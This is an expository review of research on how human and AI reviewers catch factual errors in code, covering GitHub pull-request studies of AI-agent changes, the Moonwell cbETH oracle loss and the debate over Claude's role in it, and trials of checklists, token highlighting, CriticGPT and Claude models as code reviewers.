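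When Braz and colleagues asked these 33 reviewers to explain their result, the most common reason for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge or experience, with ten mentions. Attention to other aspects of the code had five mentions, and a wrong assumption about the code had four. None of the reasons in the paper's summary concerns how neat the code looked, although people may not notice when neatness influences them. Three reviewers said that finding the flaw wasn't their job. One of them, who knew little about cryptography, expected "some separate security assessment" to deal with it.

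## What pull requests and surveys show about review in practice

Nobody plants errors in ordinary projects, so researchers study everyday review through the records it leaves. GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, publishes who commented on each pull request, what they wrote and whether a maintainer merged the changes. Several groups have used these records to compare changes written by AI agents with those written by people. The records contain a good deal about how reviewers scrutinized the changes, but very little about the errors they missed.

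### Who looks at an agent's changes

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises many of these studies. One of them, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers. A person had visibly taken part in the remaining 15.9%.

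Duma and colleagues also compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from projects that had both. The human ones got about as little attention as the agent ones, so the neglect doesn't seem specific to AI-generated code. The last row below is calculated from their counts.

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Any recorded review** | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| **A person took part** | 30.1% | 30.8% |
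| **Human comments that were commands to an AI agent** | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| **Human comments per pull request, without commands to agents or other tools** | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People took part equally often but wrote about 40% fewer ordinary comments on the agents' changes. This could mean lighter scrutiny, but a reviewer who finds a wrong constant may tell the agent to fix it, and that would count as a command rather than an ordinary comment. The ordinary comments include remarks as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me), and the comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the changes. Duma and colleagues also had to count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though a maintainer may have read every line.

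How often agents' pull requests get independent review also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In a separate analysis of GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems more sensible for facts embedded in code, since the developer may share the agent's mistaken belief.

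### Merges, rejections and comments

In five projects studied in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers merged 41% of agent pull requests, almost all from an agent called Devin, and 80% of human ones. One might expect them to merge more of the agents' changes if polish won reviewers over. The gap arose at approval. Someone other than the pull request's author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and maintainers then merged nearly all approved changes from both groups.

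Acceptance rates are much higher in other samples. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests, more than half of them without further changes. Acceptance seems to depend heavily on the project and on who submits the change. A developer who submits an agent's work from their own account may already have discarded its worst changes.

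A pull request can be rejected without anyone having found an error in it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a study of rejected agent pull requests in which the main causes were abandonment by reviewers, duplication, and failing builds or tests. Comments posted from a person's account may also have been written by AI. In one of the five projects in *Merged, Not Measured*, AI agents wrote reviews for 220 of 283 agent pull requests and posted them from the maintainer's account.

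*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have been more thorough, or they may have had to repeat themselves because the first correction was wrong. The study covers only code that drew line comments, and in other research that Farrag describes, the median pull request had none, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

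Haider and Zimmermann provide the best available count of what reviewers discuss. They sorted 19,450 review comments on 3,177 agent pull requests into twelve themes. Functional correctness was the most common, followed by refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), documentation and style. Functional correctness presumably includes comments about logic errors as well as wrong constants, so the count doesn't show how often reviewers question facts. It also includes no human pull requests for comparison.

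Farrag measured how often reviewers mention things that the diff doesn't contain, which is closer to a factual check. Of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests, 6.5% named an existing part of the project outside the change. One reviewer, for instance, pointed out that the more usual choice was a function in a file the agent hadn't touched. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern. The true share is probably higher, because the program that matched names missed many. But the program looked only for items inside the project, so it would not have counted a comment that cited Stripe's list of currencies.

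### Whether reviewers relax with experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether people become less careful as they review more code written by agents. They compared earlier and later reviews by each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 0.79 in the tenth where they had the most.

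Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had become used to approving, they had a growing backlog, or they had good reason to trust the agents more. They favour the first, combined with a heavier workload, partly because reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who looks just as hard at code with fewer faults will approve more and comment less. All the main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

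In the same projects, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone, as they might if they were simply rushing. But busy reviewers could still have spent less time on agents' changes so that they could read their colleagues' changes properly.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. They regard this as the opposite trend. The two results may be compatible, since more agent pull requests could be getting a review while frequent reviewers write less in each one. Yu and colleagues' data also end roughly when this decline begins, so the periods barely overlap.

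### Problems that stay in the code

Researchers can also follow faults after the code has entered a project. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, did this for 304,362 commits from 6,275 GitHub projects. They selected commits in which an AI tool had left an explicit trace, such as its account name or a line crediting it as co-author. Their method had three steps:

1. They ran programs that search code for suspicious patterns on each changed file, as it stood before and after the commit.
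2. They attributed a problem to the commit if it appeared only afterwards and on a line that the commit had changed.
3. They ran the same programs on the project's latest version and looked for the same kind of problem in similar surrounding code.

The programs flagged 484,606 new problems, and 24.2% of those that the researchers could track were still in the latest version of the code. In a later revision of the paper, which covers 302,600 commits, the figure is 22.7%. About nine in ten problems were maintainability problems, such as unused variables. Security problems were the most likely to remain, at 41.1% in the first version of the analysis.

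These percentages don't measure the share of errors that reviewers missed, because Liu and colleagues didn't check whether anyone had reviewed the commits, and some of the flagged code may have been harmless. A problem also counted as resolved if someone deleted the whole file for an unrelated reason. The study had no comparison set of purely human commits, which are hard to identify because developers often use AI without leaving a trace.

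The method also misses most wrong facts, because it excludes configuration files and the programs accept any valid value. In a project for Intel's depth cameras, for example, Copilot replaced a waiting time with a named constant but never defined it. The mistake remained for more than three weeks, until a maintainer set the constant to 3 seconds. The analysis caught the mistake because the constant had no value, but it would have missed a wrong value, such as 30 seconds.

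### Facts in instruction files

Reviewers do question facts in at least one kind of file, the instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` that tell coding agents in ordinary prose how to work in a project, for example which commands to run. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* collected 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. It then checked reviewers' objections against the project, the pull request author's replies and later edits.

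The resulting benchmark contains 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised in 468 pull requests. The researchers tested three AI reviewers on the 446 pull requests they could reconstruct, which contained 1,912 of the concerns. Of these, 199 were about factual accuracy, meaning that the file said something false about the project, its tools or their versions. Another 69 were about outdated statements, and 38 were about things that had never existed, such as a folder the project didn't have. One human reviewer objected that a command described as running certain checks also ran a full build of the web interface. The AI reviewers, given the same changes and the whole project, each found at most 10 of the 199 factual errors.

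There are several likely reasons why people raise such objections here but seldom seem to in code. A sentence makes its claim explicit, whereas someone reading `"KWD": 2` has to work out what it claims about Kuwaiti money before they can doubt it. Prose also has no type checker or test suite whose green mark might reassure reviewers. But familiarity may matter most. A maintainer usually knows what the project's own commands do and can correct a false description from memory, but may not know how many fils make a dinar.

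About a third of the changes to instruction files came from AI tools or from people who acknowledged using them. In 139 cases, a person and an AI reviewer both reviewed a change that included an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of those cases, the person raised a substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed. Fluent AI text evidently doesn't stop people from objecting when they recognize a problem. The researchers didn't compare fluent text with rougher text, so polish may still have discouraged some objections.

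The study doesn't give a detection rate for human reviewers, because the benchmark contains only errors that somebody noticed. Only 792 of the 2,870 pull requests (27.6%) received a comment that evaluated the instruction file. In another 949, reviewers discussed only other parts of the change. The lack of automatic checks may encourage people to question facts, but it doesn't ensure that they read the file.

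### What practitioners say they do

Records of comments can't show why people review as they do, so some researchers study what practitioners write and say. Agarwal and colleagues based their theory of code review on 3,100 texts drawn from a collection of 38,709 articles and Reddit threads. A language model labelled the claims in the 3,100 texts and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then used these labels to build, largely by hand, a causal model with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

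Many of the relationships run through what they call review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change. These are some of the main influences on it:

| Factor | Effect on review depth | Practitioners' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **More code to review** | Lowers it | People skim to keep up |
| **Polished, conventional code** | Lowers it | The code looks safe |
| **Scepticism about AI** | Raises it | Reviewers look for hidden faults |
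| **Review rules and clear responsibility** | Raise it | Reviewers must answer for the result |

One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". The model also includes effects that could offset this. For example, people become more sceptical when they notice that an AI system's output varies between runs. The model also contains a vicious circle in which shallow reviews leave people understanding the program less well, which makes their next reviews worse.

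The large number of texts the model was trained on doesn't confirm it. Enthusiasts and companies with something to sell write a disproportionate share of this material, and AI may have written some of it. Thousands of people can also repeat a plausible idea without testing it.

In surveys, however, practitioners report being more cautious with AI pull requests than with human ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about both. (*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to draw on the same survey.) Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human one. Respondents were also less inclined to accept test coverage as sufficient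 evidence for AI code and more inclined to work through critical cases themselves.

These people describe becoming more vigilant. But they were reporting general attitudes, and in the eye-tracking experiments some reviewers' accounts didn't match where they had looked. A reviewer can sincerely distrust AI code and still approve a particular change because nothing in it seems wrong.

The 2026 LeadDev survey, reported in VentureBeat (Kerner, 2026), covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the respondents, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When asked how well they understood the code, 58% said they grasped its intent but not every detail,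 and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Reviewers in either group would probably miss the dinar error, which is a detail in code with a clear purpose and a passing test.

The 82% figure is hard to reconcile with the 15.9% of agent pull requests in which Duma and colleagues saw a person take part. Some of the difference may be real, because companies can require reviews that volunteer projects don't. Reading without commenting leaves no record for researchers to count. People may also exaggerate how much they review. CodeRabbit benefits if customers believe that human reviewers can't keep up, so there is reason to look for the same results from a source with no product to sell.

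### More code and less time

Half of the LeadDev respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. If a team receives 25% more pull requests, each 25% longer, and spends the same hours on review, the time per line falls to 1 ÷ (1.25 × 1.25), or 64% of what it was. Reviewers would then probably miss more errors even if the additional code were poorly formed.

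When a team adopts AI tools, its code may become tidier while the amount of code grows. Comparing reviews before and after adoption can't separate the effects of the two, and none of the pull request studies described here compared tidy and untidy changes under the same workload.

Pressure can also make reviewers less lenient. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that AI had reduced the merge rate of one-time contributors by about 18%. Overloaded maintainers can save time by rejecting pull requests from people they don't know, which takes less effort than even a quick review and is less risky than approving code unread.

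Differences in the work itself also complicate comparisons between agents' and people's pull requests. Studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's. The type of change can matter too. Suppose reviewers leave one comment on every documentation change and three on every new feature, whoever wrote it. If 70% of agents' changes but only 30% of people's are documentation, and the rest are new features, agents' changes will average 1.6 comments and people's 2.4, even though reviewers treat both alike.

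### Errors that nobody has noticed

An approval without comments looks the same on GitHub whether the reviewer checked every value against its documentation, read the code but missed a mistake, or never opened the file. A wrong value that gets through goes unnoticed until it causes a problem, as at the lending service Moonwell, where a wrong price setting led to losses.

Researchers could trace later corrections back to the pull requests that introduced the errors. That would find only the errors that somebody eventually noticed, and it would overrepresent errors that crash a program. If an error charges Kuwaiti customers a tenth of the price, for example, they have little reason to report it. The method would also make recent code look better than older code, because people have had less time to find faults in it. Companies could at least count the failures they know about, but only 22%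 of the LeadDev respondents said that their organisations track defects that reach production.

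## A case of a wrong price setting that passed every review

On 15 February 2026, a wrong value at Moonwell cost people money within minutes. The code and transactions are public, so outsiders could trace the loss to the pull request that caused it.

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of blockchain programs that lends some users' deposits to others. Borrowers first put up assets as collateral, which others can seize if the loan becomes unsafe. The protocol values the collateral using a price feed, or oracle, which brings outside data such as market prices onto the blockchain.

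### The missing multiplication

The collateral in this case was cbETH, a token from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It stands for ether that earns rewards over time, so one cbETH is worth slightly more than one ether. Its dollar price takes one multiplication:

```
dollars per cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether
                  = 1.12 × about 1,964
                  = about 2,200
```

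The new setting left out the second factor. According to Moonwell's report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate", so the protocol treated 1.12 ether as 1.12 dollars. As with the Kuwaiti dinar, a correct number had the wrong unit, but this error was a factor of almost two thousand, compared with ten for the dinar.

A reviewer could have looked up the unit. Chainlink's page for this feed, *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, lists ether as the quote asset, which means the feed's answer is in ether. The page's heading also calls the feed an exchange rate, but the product type further down is "Price", which could mislead somebody who read only that line.

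CoinDesk, Protos and Rekt, which all covered the loss, don't print the faulty setting. An earlier change to the project's code, Moonwell's *Merge branch 'main' into fix/oev-wrapper*, gives an idea of what such a setting looks like. For wrsETH, another token based on ether, it adds these two names to a list:

```
CHAINLINK_wrsETH_ETH_EXCHANGE_RATE
CHAINLINK_wrsETH_COMPOSITE_ORACLE
```

Each name stands for a 42-character blockchain address. If the cbETH setting followed this pattern, the wrong choice looked as neat as the right one. But it may have been easier to question than the dinar's `2`, because a reviewer who paused at the words "ETH exchange rate" could have worked out that the result wasn't in dollars.

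### From a wrong price to bad debt

The setting took effect at 18:01 UTC. When a borrower's collateral falls below the required value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and automated trading programs compete to do it first. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) explains that these programs could now take one cbETH for about every dollar of debt they repaid.

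Suppose a borrower has deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and owes $10,000. At the wrong price, the collateral is worth $11.20. A bot repays about $11 of the loan and takes all ten tokens. The borrower still owes about $9,989 but has no collateral left and little reason to repay, so the protocol is left with bad debt.

Bots seized 1,096 cbETH in this way, worth about $2.44 million according to CoinDesk. A smaller group of users instead deposited very little and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous and strongly opinionated account, puts the total bad debt at $1,779,044.83 across eleven assets. More than half, $1.03 million, was in cbETH, so the smaller group may have caused much of the damage.

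Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the wrong price and cut the borrowing limit to almost nothing within four minutes. That stopped new loans, but bots could still liquidate existing ones. Correcting the price took five days because it required a vote and a waiting period that nobody could bypass.

A later repayment plan put the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base*. This figure shouldn't be added to the bad debt. In the example above, the plan would count nearly all of the $22,000 as the borrower's loss, even if the borrower kept the $10,000 loan.

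### What each check could have seen

The faulty setting came with pull request 578, which changed four files to let Moonwell collect part of the profit that fast traders make by acting first on a new price. The table combines Rekt's account of the checks with what each check could have detected.

| Check | Result | What it could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | Did not stop the change | Whether the price was above zero, but not whether it was realistic |
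| **GitHub Copilot's automated review** | Four comments, none of which caught the error | The changed files, and possibly the name of the feed |
| **Human review** | Approved | The same files, plus Chainlink's page and the resulting price if the reviewer looked them up |
| **Governance vote** | 99.1% in favour | The public proposal and code, though many voters probably relied on the earlier reviews |

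The press accounts seem to disagree about the tests. Some describe the testing as inadequate, while Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy pointed out that tests did exist. Both are right. According to Rekt, one commit in the pull request added this line:

```solidity
assertTrue(answer > 0);
```

Here `answer` is the price from the feed. The line catches a price of zero or below, but 1.12 passes. Ohtamaa complained that "there was no test case for price sanity", either in the tests or in the live system.

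Rekt doesn't report who did the human review, how long it took or what the reviewer looked up. The reviewer may have read every line and trusted the feed, or may have skimmed all four files.

Four checks are much more effective than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each independently missed half of such errors, one in sixteen would get past all four. But if all four relied on the same files and none involved comparing the price with the market, the last three might add almost nothing to the first. The vote was especially likely to add little, since voters had reason to think that someone more expert had already checked the code.

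If the original change had the same five-day waiting period as a correction, the public could also have examined it then.

### Looking at the price instead of the code

Anthias Labs took four minutes to notice an error that had passed every earlier check. The people and programs watching the live system could see the resulting price, so they didn't need to be more careful than the reviewers to catch the error. Almost anyone who follows cryptocurrency would know that $1.12 is absurdly low for a token worth more than an ether.

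A plausibility check would have put that price in front of somebody, or stopped the change automatically, before it went live. In Moonwell's testing language, it could look like this invented line:

```solidity
assertApproxEqRel(answer, marketPrice, 0.05e18);
```

The line fails if the feed's price differs from `marketPrice` by more than 5%. The market price has to come from another source, such as an exchange. If the test's author had calculated it from the same cbETH-to-ether rate, both numbers would have been 1.12 and the test would have passed despite the wrong price.

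An even simpler test would have been to run pull request 578 on a copy of the blockchain and compare each asset's price just before and just after. The pull request changed who profited from price updates and had no reason to change any price, so a fall from $2,200 to $1.12 would have stood out even to a tester who had never heard of cbETH. The earlier change to Moonwell's code includes instructions for an AI agent that writes and reviews such programs. They list "fork testing", which means testing on such a copy, along with "100% test coverage" and "oracle security", but they don't include comparing a price with the market.

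If the setting had instead left out the 1.12 and valued cbETH like ordinary ether, the price would have been about $1,964, which is 11% too low. A check that allowed a 20% difference would have missed that error.

Moonwell had an earlier warning in November 2025, when a Chainlink feed valued a single wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether, or roughly $5.8 billion, as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports. An attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds. That fault was in the feed, not in a setting, but the protocol accepted an impossible price in both cases, so the gap in its defences existed before the pull request.

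Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, reports two more incidents, a price discrepancy in October 2025 and an attack in August 2026. The August attack was a different problem. The attacker reportedly spent $7 million driving up the price of a thinly traded token called MAMO and then borrowed against it. Checking against the market price would have been little help, because that price had itself risen.

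### The dispute over Claude's part

The case became famous because the commit message named Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest model, as co-author. The security auditor Krum Pashov drew attention to this, and people soon blamed the loss on "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI write code and barely reading it.

A co-author line shows that the model contributed to a commit, but not which lines it wrote. Rekt lists what Claude contributed to this one:

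- a correction to how the code validated a signed number
- a way to avoid setting up the same oracle twice
- the removal of an unused import
- the test that the price is above zero

The choice of price feed isn't on the list, so Rekt's evidence doesn't support its conclusion that "the AI made the error". Claude may have chosen the feed in another commit, the human contributor may have chosen it, or somebody may have copied it from an older file. The list supports only a weaker criticism, that Claude worked on a test of this price and didn't notice that the price was wrong.

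Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor Pashov later softened the criticism of the model, accepting that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Pashov still faulted the project for not testing rigorously enough.

By then the first version of the story had spread. An OECD database entry, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, attributes the loss to AI-generated code in its title, although its text, which an AI system wrote, says that a human could have made the error.

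Ohtamaa also gave Claude the pull request and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why this made the ether rate wrong. Even a correct answer would be little evidence that Claude could catch the error in an ordinary review, because Ohtamaa had already told it that an address was wrong and that the ether rate was affected. Reviewers in the study by Braz and colleagues found more flaws after a much vaguer hint.

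### Whether tidy code hid the error

Several commentators thought the problem was partly that the code looked good. Rekt called Claude's contributions tidy and careful. Patrick Collins of the security company Cyfrin said that "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good".

Of the surface cues in the code, the test that the price is above zero is the most likely to have reduced scrutiny. Unlike neat indentation, it concerns the value that was wrong. A reviewer who saw it might have moved on, assuming somebody had already checked the prices.

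Nobody has published what the reviewers thought of the code or whether the test reassured them. The wrong value got past several reviews even though it was off by a factor of two thousand and the team was handling other people's money. The case doesn't show that the reviewers would have done better with rougher code. It also doesn't show how often such errors get through, because this one became known only because it cost money.

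AI polish probably had little effect on how the setting itself looked. If it was a name from a list like the one for wrsETH, a hurried human would have typed the same characters as a language model. Even in an untidy pull request, the name would have been the same, and the reviewer would still have needed to ask whether the feed returned a price in dollars.

Haste is another possible explanation. Protos reports that the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits in the past week, or about one every ten minutes, day and night. Some may have been automatic or trivial, but at anything like that pace, neither the contributor nor a colleague could have looked up many price feeds.

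## Trials of ways to help reviewers catch wrong facts

A reminder to check every price feed would probably have achieved little at the pace the Moonwell contributor's profile suggests. Teams can also point reviewers to the riskiest parts of a change, add an AI reviewer, or have software check the fact so that nobody has to know it. Researchers have tested prompts, checklists, highlighting and AI reviewers in controlled trials, but rarely with errors in facts embedded in code.

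### Telling reviewers what to look for

The MD5 experiment by Braz and colleagues is the best evidence that directing attention helps with an embedded fact. The code also contained a flaw that reviewers could find by reasoning. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to four versions of the task:

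| Instructions | Reviewers | Found MD5 | Found the logged password |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None about security** | 33 | 21% | 3% |
| **Look for security faults** | 41 | 61% | 46% |
| **The same, with a 22-question checklist** | 35 | 57% | 46% |
| **The same, with 7 questions chosen for this code** | 41 | 68% | 46% |

The paper misprints the 68% as 61%, but its count of 28 out of 41 gives 68%. It also describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 vulnerability roughly tripled.

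The checklists brought no significant benefit, even though the shorter one contained only questions relevant to the code. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The instruction seems to have worked mainly by making people use what they already knew. Those who found MD5 usually said they had known it was unsafe, while those who missed it despite the instruction most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience.

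A one-line instruction takes almost no time. It is unclear whether it causes more false alarms, because the researchers scored only whether people found the two flaws. The instruction also told reviewers what kind of fault to look for, which a team often won't know in advance. Reviewers who see the same line on every pull request may stop noticing it.

A more general checklist helped less in a trial by Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022). They hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. Each developer reviewed three changes to a text editor that together contained 22 functional defects. One group had no aid, and another had an 18-question checklist with at least one question relevant to each defect. A third had a guided version of the checklist that went through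 the code piece by piece, highlighted the relevant part and required an answer before moving on.

| | No aid | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defects found** | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| **Average total time** | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |
| **Median total time** | 42 minutes | 46 minutes | 53 minutes |

The overall differences in defects found were not significant. The guided version did best on the shortest change, where its users found 20.0% of the defects and unaided reviewers found 7.4%. However, that change had only three defects. Most participants did not regularly review code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. People who find so few defects may not understand the code well enough to answer a checklist's questions, so the trial is weak evidence of what experienced reviewers would do.

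Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues did not report factual errors separately, and neither of their performance measures (defects found, and defects found per unit of time) accounts for false alarms. For facts embedded in code, the wording of a checklist question probably matters. A reviewer can tick "Are the constants correct?" after a glance at the table, but would find it harder to answer "Which page gives the number of decimals for each currency?" without opening the page.

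### Highlighting code that may be wrong

A reviewer could check fewer facts if the code editor marked the doubtful ones. A language model writes code one token (a word, symbol or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting low-probability tokens helps programmers.

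The researchers asked 30 employees of a large technology company to correct three short Python programs written by Codex, which contained syntax and logic errors. Participants had up to ten minutes for each program. Each participant corrected one program without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change. To identify those tokens, the researchers had other programmers correct the same code beforehand and marked each token that at least four out of six had changed.

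| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average time** | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| **Tests passed** | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Highlights based on edits saved about a minute compared with those based on probability. They saved 40 seconds compared with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant. The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as the word `class`.

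Even the better highlights could give false reassurance. In one program they marked a single unwanted zero. Deleting it made all the tests pass, but the code still failed in a case the tests didn't cover, and nothing drew attention to that failure.

A low probability means that a token is unusual in its context, not necessarily wrong. Suppose that 90 of every 100 workflow files in a model's training data use `actions/checkout@v4`. The model may then give `v4` a probability of about 0.9, even if newer releases exist. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted tokens below about 0.69, so `v4` would not be highlighted. The `2` in the dinar entry would probably go unmarked too, because most currencies have two decimal places. But if the model gives equal probability to three suitable variable names, `total`, `amount` and `price`, each gets about 0.33, and the editor highlights a harmless choice.

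Highlights based on edits have a different weakness. The researchers already knew how other people had corrected the same programs. They suggest that a general tool could learn from large records of programmers' edits, but those records would contain few corrections of errors that programmers don't notice. If hundreds of people have accepted two decimals for the dinar, the tool will learn that the entry rarely needs changing.

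JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes showing signals of risk and confidence next to the parts of a code change they apply to. It draws on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals, but did not test whether the signals help people find errors.

### OpenAI's critic of 2024

An AI reviewer may know facts that the human reviewer doesn't. In an early trial, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on errors in short pieces of code, mostly Python. Paid contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and described each one. The researchers also asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings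 to train CriticGPT.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and typically took about 50 minutes per answer.

McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments. They also suggest that the contractors lacked knowledge of the subject, such as particular Python libraries. Checking embedded facts requires this kind of knowledge, and access to manuals evidently did not make up for the lack of it. But the researchers did not report factual and logical bugs separately, so the size of the critic's advantage on facts is unknown.

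The CriticGPT researchers also tested reviews written jointly by people and the model, in which contractors started from a review that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. For this comparison, the researchers used errors that a person had previously noticed in ChatGPT's code. Raters preferred the joint reviews to those by unaided people 60.4% of the time. The joint reviews covered more of the serious problems than people's own reviews did, but no more than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than people's, so the contractors helped mostly by removing false alarms.

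That filtering can take a lot of work. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person agreed only 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem without running either. The critic's comments did not significantly help them.

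A critic's comments can also contain wrong facts. CriticGPT reviewed an encryption program from the study by Perry and colleagues that used EAX mode but discarded the tag that reveals tampering. It correctly flagged the missing tag, and it also flagged the name under which the program imported its encryption library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of its comments on this program describes an invented problem. A reviewer who didn't know the library would have to look up both claims. In a post on OpenAI's website, McAleese and Trębacz acknowledge that people who label training data sometimes make mistakes after seeing a critic's invented problems.

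OpenAI has since replaced this critic with reviewers that can search a whole project and run its code. According to OpenAI, both abilities help the reviewers find more errors and make fewer false claims. The company prioritizes accurate comments over finding more errors, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. As a result, the reviewers will leave out some errors they could have reported.

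More review comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers catch more serious defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but didn't find more of the serious defects.

### Claude 5.5 models as reviewers

More recent models still approve many wrong changes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but the researchers' final count was 55 wrong and 35 correct. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check every change.

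Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The models could read the project's files and run tests but had no internet access.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches approved | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus, low** | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| **Opus, high** | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| **Sonnet, low** | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
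| **Sonnet, high** | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| **Haiku, low** | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| **Haiku, high** | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

A typical review took a minute or less at every setting. Haiku at medium effort had the highest false alarm rate, 20%. Only the Opus part followed a publicly registered plan, so the results for the two smaller models are exploratory.

How much these reviews would help depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one in six incoming patches is wrong, about one in eleven of the patches Opus approves at medium effort would still be wrong.

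The false approval rates depend on how the researchers decided which patches were wrong. They first labeled the patches using the results of the stronger SWE-ABS tests. After collecting the reviews, they rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules. AI agents applied the rules, each researcher checked 30 patches, and the first author made the final decisions. Eight labels changed from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. No independent person checked the labels, although the main conclusions were the same with the original labels.

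Even after this correction, some of the "wrong" patches may have been acceptable. A Claude model judged that the original problem report clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 of the 55 cases and did not require it in 32. At high effort, Opus approved 1 of those 6 patches and 17 of the 32. Opus's true rate of missed errors may therefore be well below 45%, but 6 patches are too few to estimate it.

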